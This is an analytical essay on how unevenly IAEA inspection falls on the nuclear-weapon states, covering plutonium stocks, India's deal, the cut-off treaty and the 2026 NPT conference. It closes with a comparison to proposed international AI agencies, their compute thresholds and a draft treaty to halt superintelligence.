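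The facility counts are firmer. Japan had 126 facilities under safeguards in 2023, including 64 power reactors, 19 research reactors and similar installations, and 6 reprocessing plants. Some are tiny, such as teaching reactors at universities. The agency also counts plants that no longer operate, such as the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, plants that are being dismantled, and a few that are only planned. An inspector may have little to do at many of these facilities. Still, Japan had more than twelve times as many facilities under safeguards as the five states combined, but about one-fortieth as much separated civilian plutonium.

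Germany is an even more extreme case. It had 65 facilities under safeguards in 2023, although it has closed its power reactors and has reported no separated plutonium in the country for five years running. In 1967 its government worried that inspection would burden German industry more than its competitors. By this measure it was right, although much of what inspectors now look at there is spent fuel.

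Iran had 21 facilities on the list in 2023, three of which enriched uranium. Before the American strikes of June 2025, it held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Britain's separated civilian plutonium amounts to more than 1,600 times as many significant quantities.

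The agency has since lost track of much of the Iranian material. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the agency's June 2026 report gave too little detail on where the enriched uranium was and omitted several sites where it might be buried. Governments treat ten missing significant quantities in Iran as a crisis but show little alarm about thousands of uninspected ones in Russia, which already has nuclear weapons.

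### Why the usual method does not fit

To plan inspections in a non-nuclear-weapon state, the agency's analysts map the state's possible paths to a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and sort the paths into three bands: two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more.

The agency inspects shorter paths more heavily, as well as paths that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. For each step on a path, it sets a target probability of detecting that step. A team then picks the visits, measurements and checks that would meet the targets. One visit can serve several targets, which saves money.

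The agency revised this method to make it more consistent from state to state. By the middle of 2025 it had applied the new version to 45 states, all of them in the group with the broadest conclusion. In nearly all of them, the number of field activities stayed the same or fell. The IAEA plans to adapt the method next for the other states with comprehensive agreements, and will assess whether to apply it to the five nuclear powers only after that.

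The agency sensibly puts the five last, because one more bomb's worth of material would hardly matter in states that already have arsenals. Its method, applied literally, would rank them as the most urgent cases in the world, since they have the most sensitive material and the shortest paths to a bomb. Before giving them priority, the agency would have to decide what it was trying to detect there, a question that the negotiators of the Trilateral Initiative never formally settled.

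### Plutonium that only promises cover

The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts about 232 tonnes of the world's civilian plutonium outside international safeguards. The panel notes that various obligations forbid using this plutonium for military purposes. This complicates the argument that the five states have made no promise for inspectors to test, because they have made narrower promises about particular stocks. For most of this plutonium, no international inspector checks those promises.

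The American part is the hardest to check. Of the 49.4 tonnes of surplus plutonium the United States declares, 4.6 tonnes are in mixed plutonium and uranium fuel. The other 44.8 tonnes are listed as "held elsewhere", and the panel believes that most of this is in weapon components. Without something like the Trilateral Initiative's information barriers, the United States cannot easily let anybody confirm how much surplus plutonium it has.

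The United States also disposes of some plutonium as waste. According to its reports, it had disposed of a total of 4.7 tonnes by 2022 and 5.3 tonnes by 2024. At that pace, disposing of the remaining stock would take well over a century.

Russia's civilian plutonium stock is easier to inspect in principle, because most of it comes from reprocessing power-reactor fuel and does not have the shape of a bomb. Russia could offer a store of it for inspection at any time. The stock grew by 1.2 tonnes in 2024, or 150 significant quantities. France's stock grew by 3 tonnes, or 375 significant quantities, but Euratom at least inspects it.

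These gaps matter more for the risk of theft and for any future agreement to reduce weapons than for any suspicion that Russia or the United States is making warheads from civilian plutonium. Governments negotiating such an agreement would want to know that nobody could rebuild an arsenal from uninspected civilian stocks.

### China's missing reports

China reported 40.9 kg of separated civilian plutonium at the end of 2016. As of 2 March 2026, it had not reported its stock for any year from 2017 to 2024.

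China is not breaking the NPT by failing to report its civilian plutonium, because the reports are voluntary. The United States has also missed a year, although its 2024 report included some of the figures for 2023. Inspectors do not verify the figures, so a report from China would not have settled much. But the reports were the only official source for China's civilian stock, and outsiders now have to estimate it from the size and operating record of its plants.

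The stock may have grown a good deal. China has been building two fast reactors at Xiapu, on its south-eastern coast, and new reprocessing plants in Gansu province in the north-west. The agency had not selected either project for inspection by 2023.

Fast reactors are hard to classify as civilian or military. Their cores run on plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and operators can surround the core with a blanket of uranium-238, which gradually turns into plutonium. If they remove the blanket early, its plutonium contains very little plutonium-240 and is better suited to weapons than plutonium from an ordinary power reactor. The same reactor can also make electricity and fuel for other reactors, which China gives as its reason for building one.

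Inspectors could help tell these uses apart. At a selected reactor they would know how much blanket material went in and when it came out, and at a selected reprocessing plant they would measure the plutonium that operators separated from it. They could not stop China from using the plutonium in weapons, but other governments would learn whether a plant China described as civilian was supplying civilian reactors.

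China may have ordinary reasons for not reporting. It may not want to reveal how quickly its reprocessing industry is developing, or may see no reason to publish figures that outsiders would use to estimate its arsenal. It may also want to keep open the option of using civilian plutonium in warheads. The missing reports are consistent with all three explanations, so they are weak evidence for any one of them.

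The quantities could soon be much larger. Each of the Gansu plants is designed to process about 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is roughly 1% plutonium, so one plant at full capacity would separate about 2 tonnes a year. That is 250 significant quantities, or nearly 50 times the stock China last reported.

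## The dispute over unequal inspection, 1970 to 2026

Non-nuclear-weapon states have asked for more inspection in the five nuclear powers at NPT review conferences since the 1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk. They came closest to getting it in 2010, when the parties agreed by consensus to call for wider safeguards on peaceful facilities in the five. But under Action 30 of their final document, this was to be done "in the most economic and practical way possible" and within the agency's resources, and equal treatment would wait until nuclear weapons had been completely eliminated.

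In June 2013 a member of the agency's board cited Action 30 and urged the five nuclear powers to offer more facilities for inspection, particularly enrichment and reprocessing plants. This made little visible difference, since a decade later the agency was inspecting only ten facilities in those countries.

### What inspectors could learn

The oldest defence of the exemption is that inspecting a state that may lawfully build nuclear weapons verifies nothing. The IAEA took roughly this view under Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general until 2009. Officials repeatedly told Arms Control Wonk that the agency would add inspections in the five nuclear powers only if they brought a specific benefit or a member state paid for them.

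Some inspections in the nuclear powers are useful because they check a promise made by contract to a trading partner. The agency inspects one of two Russian-supplied enrichment plants in China because Russia asked for this in the supply agreement. It inspects some plutonium in France and Britain because reprocessing customers wrote safeguards into their contracts.

The fullest reply to the defenders is in *Safeguards* (2025), a paper that the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wrote for a meeting preparing the 2026 review conference. The group wants the five to accept "full-scope" safeguards under agreements whose "exclusive purpose" is to verify the five's own obligations. It cites Article I, which forbids them to spread nuclear weapons, and the duty to disarm. The phrase "exclusive purpose" echoes Article III, and the group's companion paper,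 *Verification* (2025), opens with that article.

The proposal would achieve less than the group hopes. Full-scope safeguards, as other states have them, cover only peaceful activities. The civilian accounts would still balance if one of the five gave an ally a warhead from a military store or built a hundred new warheads from old military plutonium.

The proposal would, however, stop a government from secretly moving civilian material into weapons. Inspecting one plant cannot show whether this is happening, but inspecting all of them could, as Arms Control Wonk also argues. The defenders' argument therefore holds for inspecting one more plant but not for inspecting the whole civilian industry, provided that the government also promises to keep that industry out of weapons work.

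Critics also say that the exemption hides whether the five are keeping their pledge in Article VI. Inspection could answer only part of that question, because Article VI requires states to negotiate in good faith, which inspectors cannot measure. The Non-Aligned group makes a more practical request for "baseline data", because inspectors need to know how much weapons material a state made to confirm later that it has given it up.

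Checking how much nuclear material a state has produced becomes harder with time. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, and inspectors then had to work through the operating records of its enrichment plant to judge whether it had declared all its uranium. The American programme was far larger, and when the United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996, they showed 2.8 tonnes more than the government could find, or 350 significant quantities. Most of this was probably measurement error and waste, but nobody could now prove it. The gap arose in military plants, so earlier inspection of civilian ones would not have closed it.

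### Stocks, secrets and money

The figures support the complaint that the exemption leaves the largest stocks unwatched. The agency covers only about a quarter of the five nuclear powers' separated civilian plutonium and almost none of their military material. Defenders of the exemption answer that these stocks cannot create a new nuclear power unless somebody steals them or gives them away, and that guards do more than accountants to prevent theft. But accounting would help, because a guard may not notice an employee taking a few grams at a time.

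The Non-Aligned group therefore wants the five nuclear powers to place material they no longer need for defence under permanent international verification. The 2010 review conference only encouraged the five to commit to something similar. Such an agreement would be valuable because it would make past reductions hard to reverse.

Military secrecy is the strongest objection to inspecting that surplus, since ordinary measurements of weapon parts would reveal their design. The Trilateral Initiative's information barriers were a promising answer, but no government has used them with the agency.

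Secrecy is a much weaker reason for keeping inspectors out of a commercial power station or a store of plutonium from power-reactor fuel. Japan and the Netherlands protect valuable centrifuge designs while admitting inspectors to their enrichment plants. Some governments still fear that any extension of inspections would lead to others. Russia has complained that "mission creep" could expand the agency's authority in states without comprehensive agreements, including the five nuclear powers.

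The argument that inspectors are scarce explains actual practice better than any other. In the 1990s the IAEA calculated that inspecting all civilian nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget, according to Arms Control Wonk. With that budget, the agency would have been foolish to take inspectors away from countries that could be making their first bomb.

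But the member states choose to keep the agency short of money. In June 2013 the board failed to agree on a budget for the following year, partly because of a dispute between richer and poorer countries. Members with little nuclear material see no reason to pay more for inspecting anybody. The Non-Aligned group asks for full inspection of the five nuclear powers, but it also wants the agency to take account of differences in what its members can be expected to pay.

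The obvious remedy is for the five to pay for their own inspection. Arms Control Wonk suggests that the agency might divide future costs according to the work each state requires. Nuclear-weapon states already make large voluntary contributions, but the board member who cited Action 30 worried that relying on this money threatened the agency's independence. A compulsory charge would avoid much of this problem, because a government could not withdraw the money when it disliked a finding, but the five would have to agree to it.

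### Who bears the burden

The complaint that safeguards burden only the law-abiding was a commercial one in 1967, when Canada, West Germany and Japan worried about their nuclear industries. Those industries have since operated under inspection for decades. Canada, Germany and Japan are among the twelve states that submitted the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). Its safeguards recommendations ask non-nuclear-weapon states to accept both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, and do not mention the voluntary offers. The commercial complaint seems to have faded, at least among the states that first made it.

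The complaint about fairness has lasted longer, and critics say it makes it harder to win support for stricter rules. In its 2008 defence strategy, for example, Brazil refused to accept further inspection duties unless the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. In 2025 the Non-Aligned group insisted that voluntary measures should not become legal obligations. This resistance matters for the additional protocol, which the agency needs to look for secret plants.

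A government that dislikes inspection has other reasons to refuse a protocol, but it can respectably cite unfairness in public. According to Arms Control Wonk, inspecting more plants in the five nuclear-weapon states is unlikely to persuade reluctant states to support other non-proliferation measures, since most of them care much more about disarmament. The 1990 review conference fits this view. It discussed the effectiveness of safeguards at length but broke down over disarmament, a test ban and guarantees against nuclear attack, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

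So the exemption probably weakens the case for stricter rules somewhat, but ending it would not by itself win the argument. A modest number of extra inspections would help even less, because the legal difference would remain.

### India's civil list

India called the NPT discriminatory and refused to sign it. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test led the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which from 1992 made full-scope safeguards a condition of most nuclear trade. This left India short of imported uranium and reactors.

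In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed that India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. In return, the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India.

India published its separation plan in March 2006. It offered to place 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building under safeguards, in stages up to 2014. Six of the 14 would have been inspected anyway under supply contracts, so the plan added eight. The remaining eight of the 22 stayed outside safeguards. India itself decided which facilities to include, mainly by judging whether inspections would harm its national security.

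India also kept its fast breeder reactors off the list. Anil Kakodkar, the head of its atomic energy commission, had argued publicly that the country needed the breeder programme for both energy and the nuclear deterrent. Inspectors would visit one reprocessing plant in Tarapur only while it was handling safeguarded fuel.

The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope rule on 6 September, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tighter conditions. This put India's treatment between that of Japan and that of the United States.

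| | Japan | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspection may take place | All peaceful nuclear activities | Facilities that India lists | Facilities that the United States lists and the agency selects |
| Must the agency inspect there? | Yes | Yes | Only at selected facilities |
| May the state take safeguarded material for weapons? | No | No | Yes, after giving notice |
| May it make weapons material elsewhere? | No | Yes | Yes |

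India's agreement is stricter than the American one at the facilities it covers, because India has no general right to take a reactor off the list of inspected facilities when it wants plutonium for bombs. Critics worried that India might try to end inspection by relying on a clause in the preamble that mentions "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop, but the body of the agreement gives no such right.

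A larger worry was that imports would free India's own uranium for weapons. One of its typical 220-megawatt reactors burns roughly 30 tonnes of natural uranium a year. If India bought that fuel abroad and briefly irradiated 30 tonnes of its own uranium in a military reactor, it could obtain about 27 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for three bombs. Inspectors at the power reactor would find nothing wrong. Outsiders cannot easily know whether India has done this on any scale, because the agency does not inspect India's military reactors.

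Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal, including ElBaradei, thought that inspecting more Indian reactors was better than inspecting few. The deal did put more reactors under inspection, but it did not require India to stop making weapons material, and it gave other states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty an example to cite. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. India had a large market, a growing economy and the support of the United States, which wanted a partner in Asia, while Pakistan had a record of nuclear smuggling through the network of its scientist A. Q. Khan.

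The Indian case suggests that a late entrant can gain part of the exemption without any change to the treaty, if enough powerful states want to trade with it. The bargain still gives other states little reason to stay outside the treaty, since India waited 34 years after its first test and accepted permanent inspection of the listed plants. It is worse as a precedent for a rule-based system, because the exporting countries had no agreed standard for accepting India and rejecting Pakistan.

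Most NPT members have not changed their formal position. A 2024 UN summary of a preparatory meeting records their call for states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states and bring their facilities under safeguards. It also records that the Non-Aligned states recalled a 1995 decision that nuclear suppliers should demand full-scope safeguards. Many governments that endorsed that decision also belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group when it made an exception for India.

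### A promise for inspectors to check

In September 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Such a treaty would change the argument about inspection, because the five nuclear-weapon states would make a promise much like the one non-nuclear-weapon states have already made. India, Pakistan and Israel could join on the same terms.

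In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, agreed to negotiate this fissile material cut-off treaty on terms worked out by the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon. The terms called for a "non-discriminatory" and "effectively verifiable" ban, and let governments raise the question of existing stocks during the talks.

Verification would focus on enrichment and reprocessing plants, because no state can make weapons material without one of these. Each state would declare its plants, including closed ones. Inspectors would measure what the working plants produced, then follow any plutonium or highly enriched uranium until the state had used it for a permitted purpose. They would put seals and cameras on closed plants. They would also need some way to look for secret plants, which might mean visiting military sites.

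Inspectors would have to tell new plutonium from old, since the old would remain legal. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241, about 38% of it in ten years and half in about 14. Reprocessing removes the americium, so inspectors can use the amount that has built up to estimate when the plutonium was last purified. But old plutonium that a government had purified to refurbish a warhead would look newly produced. Inspectors would need access to that work, or at least a reliable account of it.

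Submarines cause another difficulty, because the ban would still let the American and British governments produce the highly enriched uranium that fuels theirs. Inspectors could follow the uranium as far as the fuel factory, but the fuel's design is secret, so a state could declare more uranium for submarines than it needed and keep the rest for warheads.

The treaty's effect would depend heavily on whether it covered existing stocks. The table shows what the ban alone would permit, not counting promises that states have made elsewhere.

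| What a nuclear-weapon state does | Voluntary offers today | Ban on new production only | Ban that also covers existing civilian stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts newly separated civilian plutonium into warheads | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Puts civilian plutonium from before the ban into warheads | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Makes new warheads from old military plutonium | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
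| Produces highly enriched uranium for submarines | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The five recognized nuclear powers and India want to ban only new production of fissile material for weapons. Pakistan, Egypt and Iran are among the states that want existing stocks included. Pakistan is concerned about India, which has a larger stock of plutonium outside safeguards and can import uranium under the 2008 exemption. A ban on new production alone would make that difference permanent.

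Critics of a production-only ban have a good point, since the states with the most material would give up the least. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have already stopped making material for weapons. But a ban that let inspectors into every enrichment and reprocessing plant would be a large change from inspecting ten facilities. Extending the ban to civilian stocks and to military stocks declared surplus seems a reasonable middle course. It would exempt warheads and prevent governments from using civilian stocks to refill their arsenals.

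### The cost, and thirty years without a treaty

In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, estimated the work of inspecting all nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel. According to Arms Control Wonk, the laboratory found that this would add 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, or 40 for each location. That is about four times the 8,200 person-days that the IAEA's existing inspections took.

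By 2013 officials in Vienna were talking of fuller inspection of the nuclear powers costing about three times the safeguards budget, which might mean more than $300 million a year. That estimate is old, and the cost depends on how much the inspectors would cover. Visiting only enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the places that received their new products, would cost far less than visiting every power reactor. New equipment could also save labour. Even the 2013 figure is small beside the tens of billions of dollars that the United States alone spends on nuclear weapons each year, so cost would matter mainly if the agency had to pay from its ordinary budget.

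Political disputes have been a bigger obstacle. After the 1995 agreement, some governments wanted to link the talks to a timetable for disarmament. The Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 briefly revived interest, and that August the Conference on Disarmament set up a negotiating committee, which met for a few weeks before the annual session ended. China then wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused.

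In 2004 the Bush administration announced that no inspection system could effectively verify the treaty. It argued that a serious attempt would cost too much and could endanger national security secrets. These were the old arguments for the exemption that the treaty was supposed to end. The Obama administration reversed the position in 2009, and in May of that year the conference agreed on a programme of work that included the negotiations. Pakistan then blocked the programme, and the consensus rule lets one state do this indefinitely.

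Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned landmines. But a treaty without Pakistan would give India a reason to stay out, and China has not even declared a moratorium. Many of the remaining signatories would be non-nuclear-weapon states that have already given up weapons material. An expert group produced a consensus report in 2018, but governments have still not begun to negotiate. Pakistan's veto is the immediate cause, though it also lets other governments avoid deciding how much inspection they would accept.

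### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, and Do Hung Viet of Vietnam presided. The Non-Aligned group had already set out its demand for full-scope safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states including Germany and Japan, asked for less. It wanted immediate talks on a fissile material cut-off treaty, and a moratorium on producing the material for weapons by any nuclear-weapon state that had not declared one. It also asked the five to publish how much material they had made for weapons. Those figures would provide some of the baseline that the Non-Aligned group wanted, but inspectors would not check them.

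At the 11th NPT Review Conference, many non-nuclear-weapon states wanted stronger disarmament commitments with deadlines. Inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states was not the main dispute. In the second week, most states praised the draft's passages on IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

The question of who should submit to checks came up on 18 May, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). The draft under debate called on states to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency to their disarmament duties. Russia found it unacceptable to single out Article VI, the disarmament article, and proposed applying the principles to every obligation in the treaty. Iran wanted the text to say that the nuclear-weapon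 states in particular should apply them. In the next paragraph, on compliance, the United States wanted the emphasis on non-proliferation.

Russia's amendment would have taken pressure off the five nuclear powers, despite sounding even-handed, because inspectors already check whether other states meet their non-proliferation duties but do not check compliance with Article VI. Much of the rest of that debate was about whether to attach a reminder of the treaty's other duties to the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Egypt, speaking for the Arab states, opposed anything that might look like a new condition.

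Viet's third revision, which he circulated on 21 May, offered the non-nuclear-weapon states a session at each review conference on each of the five nuclear powers' national reports. The UN disarmament office would collect questions in advance. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, called this the most concrete element of the draft and noted that the five had been reluctant to accept such a procedure. It would have allowed other governments to question the five in public about their reports, but the five could still have declined to answer, and nobody would have gained the right to inspect a plant.

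The same revision dropped references to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. It also asked the five only to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce nuclear risks. To make agreement possible, Viet had cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45.

On 22 May the conference president declined to put the fourth revision of the draft forward for adoption, and the conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributed the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. By the last day, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the draft no longer accused Iran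 of non-compliance. It said only that Tehran must never develop nuclear weapons, and that sentence was still in brackets, which marked it as disputed.

In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reported that at the 2026 conference several countries were prepared to block it and the five were divided among themselves. The conference did not adopt the document, which included the question sessions, so Action 30 of 2010, with its conditions about cost, remains the last text on the voluntary offers that a review conference has adopted.

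## Who would be inspected under proposed AI agencies, 2023 to 2026

While NPT members argued over wider inspection of the nuclear powers, people in the AI industry were proposing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. A month later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, although only governments could create one.

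The idea of an international AI agency was still current in May 2026, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to start a global body that China might join. Such a body could resemble the IAEA, which includes China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

China and the other four nuclear powers all belong to the IAEA, yet the agency inspects a total of ten facilities in the five countries. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore mean an agency that inspects the strongest developers, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023, or one that the leading AI states join and help to run while keeping it out of most of their own laboratories. The phrase fits either, but the detailed proposals mostly make clear which is meant.

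### What inspectors would count

Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it as they go. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which gives inspectors something physical to look for.

Very few companies can make these chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He draws on nuclear precedents for this reason, but concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if developers no longer needed so much computing power in one place.

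Several governments have used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to pick out models for extra scrutiny. Belfield expects rules of this kind to apply to only five or ten companies. Since most leading developers are American or Chinese, an agency that used such a threshold would do most of its work in the leading AI states, whereas nuclear inspectors do most of theirs in states without the bomb.

### Certified states and withheld chips

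Under some proposals, an international body would check governments, and each government would check its own companies. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules met an international standard. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them chips. Trager's group modeled the organization on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts to stop money laundering.

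The plan holds the leading states to the same standard as everyone else, but it covers only civilian AI. A country with strict rules for its companies could presumably keep its certificate while running a large military AI programme.

Belfield's plan also begins with national rules. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run and, as the risks grew, would also submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. In one technique he describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

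An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Its work would start with safety tests by the national AI safety institutes that already cooperate, and trial inspections of data centres would come in the last phase. The IAEA divides the work with states in a similar way.

The agency itself could do little to a government that ignored it. Belfield therefore adds a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI. Under it, countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope rule.

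Every country would have the same duty to be certified, but losing access to chips would be a serious threat to a country that buys all of them abroad and a weaker one to the United States. American companies design most of the advanced chips, although factories in Taiwan make them, and Belfield would build his agreement on the export controls that Washington already runs. It is hard to see who would withhold chips from the United States if its own regulator failed the agency's test.

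China's place is less clear. The network of safety institutes that Belfield lists as the starting point has eleven members, including the United States but no Chinese body. China could in principle earn a certificate on the same terms as other states, whereas the NPT offers India no comparable route.

Belfield's last institution is the least equal. The United States and its allies would pool their largest training runs in a single public-private project, and agreements with adversaries would come only in the final phase. He argues that this would be more legitimate, safer and less adversarial than leaving the work to big technology companies or to one state. He may be right about those two alternatives, but a government outside the alliance would still need a certificate to buy chips while its rivals built the most capable systems together.

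### Inspection between rivals

Nuclear precedents also exist outside the IAEA. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews non-proliferation treaties, agreements limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests.

Under the stronger American-Soviet treaties, each government told the other the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, then checked the other's figures. They used satellites, tracked missile tests with radar, and sent inspectors to bases, where they mostly made simple measurements.

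The two states with the largest arsenals let IAEA inspectors see very little under their voluntary offers, yet they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let each other's inspectors in. Both cared greatly about secrecy, but each received the same access it gave and cared a great deal about what it would learn. An IAEA visit to an American power station gave the United States nothing comparable.

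The two governments also accepted on-site inspection in stages, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones, where more was at stake.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, and the few known attempts at serious violation were all detected. The weaker, earlier systems did worse. For example, inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret programme. The absence of known failures is limited evidence, because undetected violations would not be counted.

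For AI, Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing that no high-risk training run may start on their territory without approval from an independent safety auditor. Inspectors would rely on mechanisms built into the chips. He thinks the difficulties of secrecy, cost and law could be reduced to levels that governments managed in the nuclear case, but only with substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop ways to check a chip without exposing its user's data, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could extend it quickly later.

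In this example the leading states would be inspected, and countries further behind matter only if they might catch up. Baker notes that non-members would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred or otherwise blocked. He also includes military work. One rule he uses as an illustration, without endorsing it, would require certain safety measures in training models for autonomous weapons.

### The superintelligence draft

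The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, and a commentary on each article.

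One more French warhead would change little, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, whoever built it. They also estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Every party to their agreement therefore makes the same promise not to develop superintelligence. Inspectors would have a promise to verify in the leading states too, as they do under Article III of the NPT in states without nuclear weapons.

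The draft sorts training by size:

| Training run | Rule for every party |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and the threshold in Belfield's account is a hundred times higher than the level at which this draft prohibits training altogether.

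Counting runs would be useless if developers could hide the chips. Each party would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites open to inspection. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

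The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, which adds up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Anyone cheating with one undeclared cluster would therefore need a long time to complete a large training run, and linking a hundred clusters to speed it up would exceed the limit.

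The thresholds for AI go out of date, unlike the significant quantity set for plutonium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. After four years, a system that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, barely enough to require a report. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods, and it matters who may change the thresholds.

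An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would appoint the head of a technical body, set policy and adopt the budget, which its members would fund. In an emergency, the head could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which a thousand H100s running at half speed could do in about 12 days. France reports the run and gives the technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the company uses only approved methods. Either side can withhold approval. The inspectors may not take data away.

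An American company with the same plan would need the same two signatures, so a Chinese inspector could stop a training run in Texas. No nuclear power has given a rival such authority over its civilian industry. The articles on training and chips contain no exception for military work, and the examples of activities that might get special permission are civilian, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

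The two leading states would still have protections that France would lack. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the body saw alarming behaviour in an American model halfway through training and ordered a pause, Washington could, on a literal reading, veto the order, but France could not. The council also approves "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. Its proactive decisions require consensus, and if that rule covers these approvals, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. The drafters modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention and deal with them in a separate article, which would have to rule out such a block.

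Besides the technical body, Scher and colleagues rely on the United States and China to monitor each other. Each would keep collecting intelligence about the other and would receive information about all declared runs. If one used a veto, the other would therefore see it and might conclude that the agreement was over.

### The right to leave

A government that cannot refuse an inspection can still leave the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a limit like the one in this draft should end. He assumes that the NATO members and China have signed, no other state is close to them, and the United States is about seven months ahead of China.

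Some researchers hope that signatories could one day hold keys to each other's data centres, so that they could stop a cheat's chips by withholding a key. Finke assumes that this technology is unavailable. The great powers would then have few material reasons to comply, and cheating would mainly harm their reputations. He ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability among the qualities that signatories would want in a condition for relaxing the limit, because a state that sees no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules.

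One proposal recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. During that period, any signatory could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a month more than the NPT requires.

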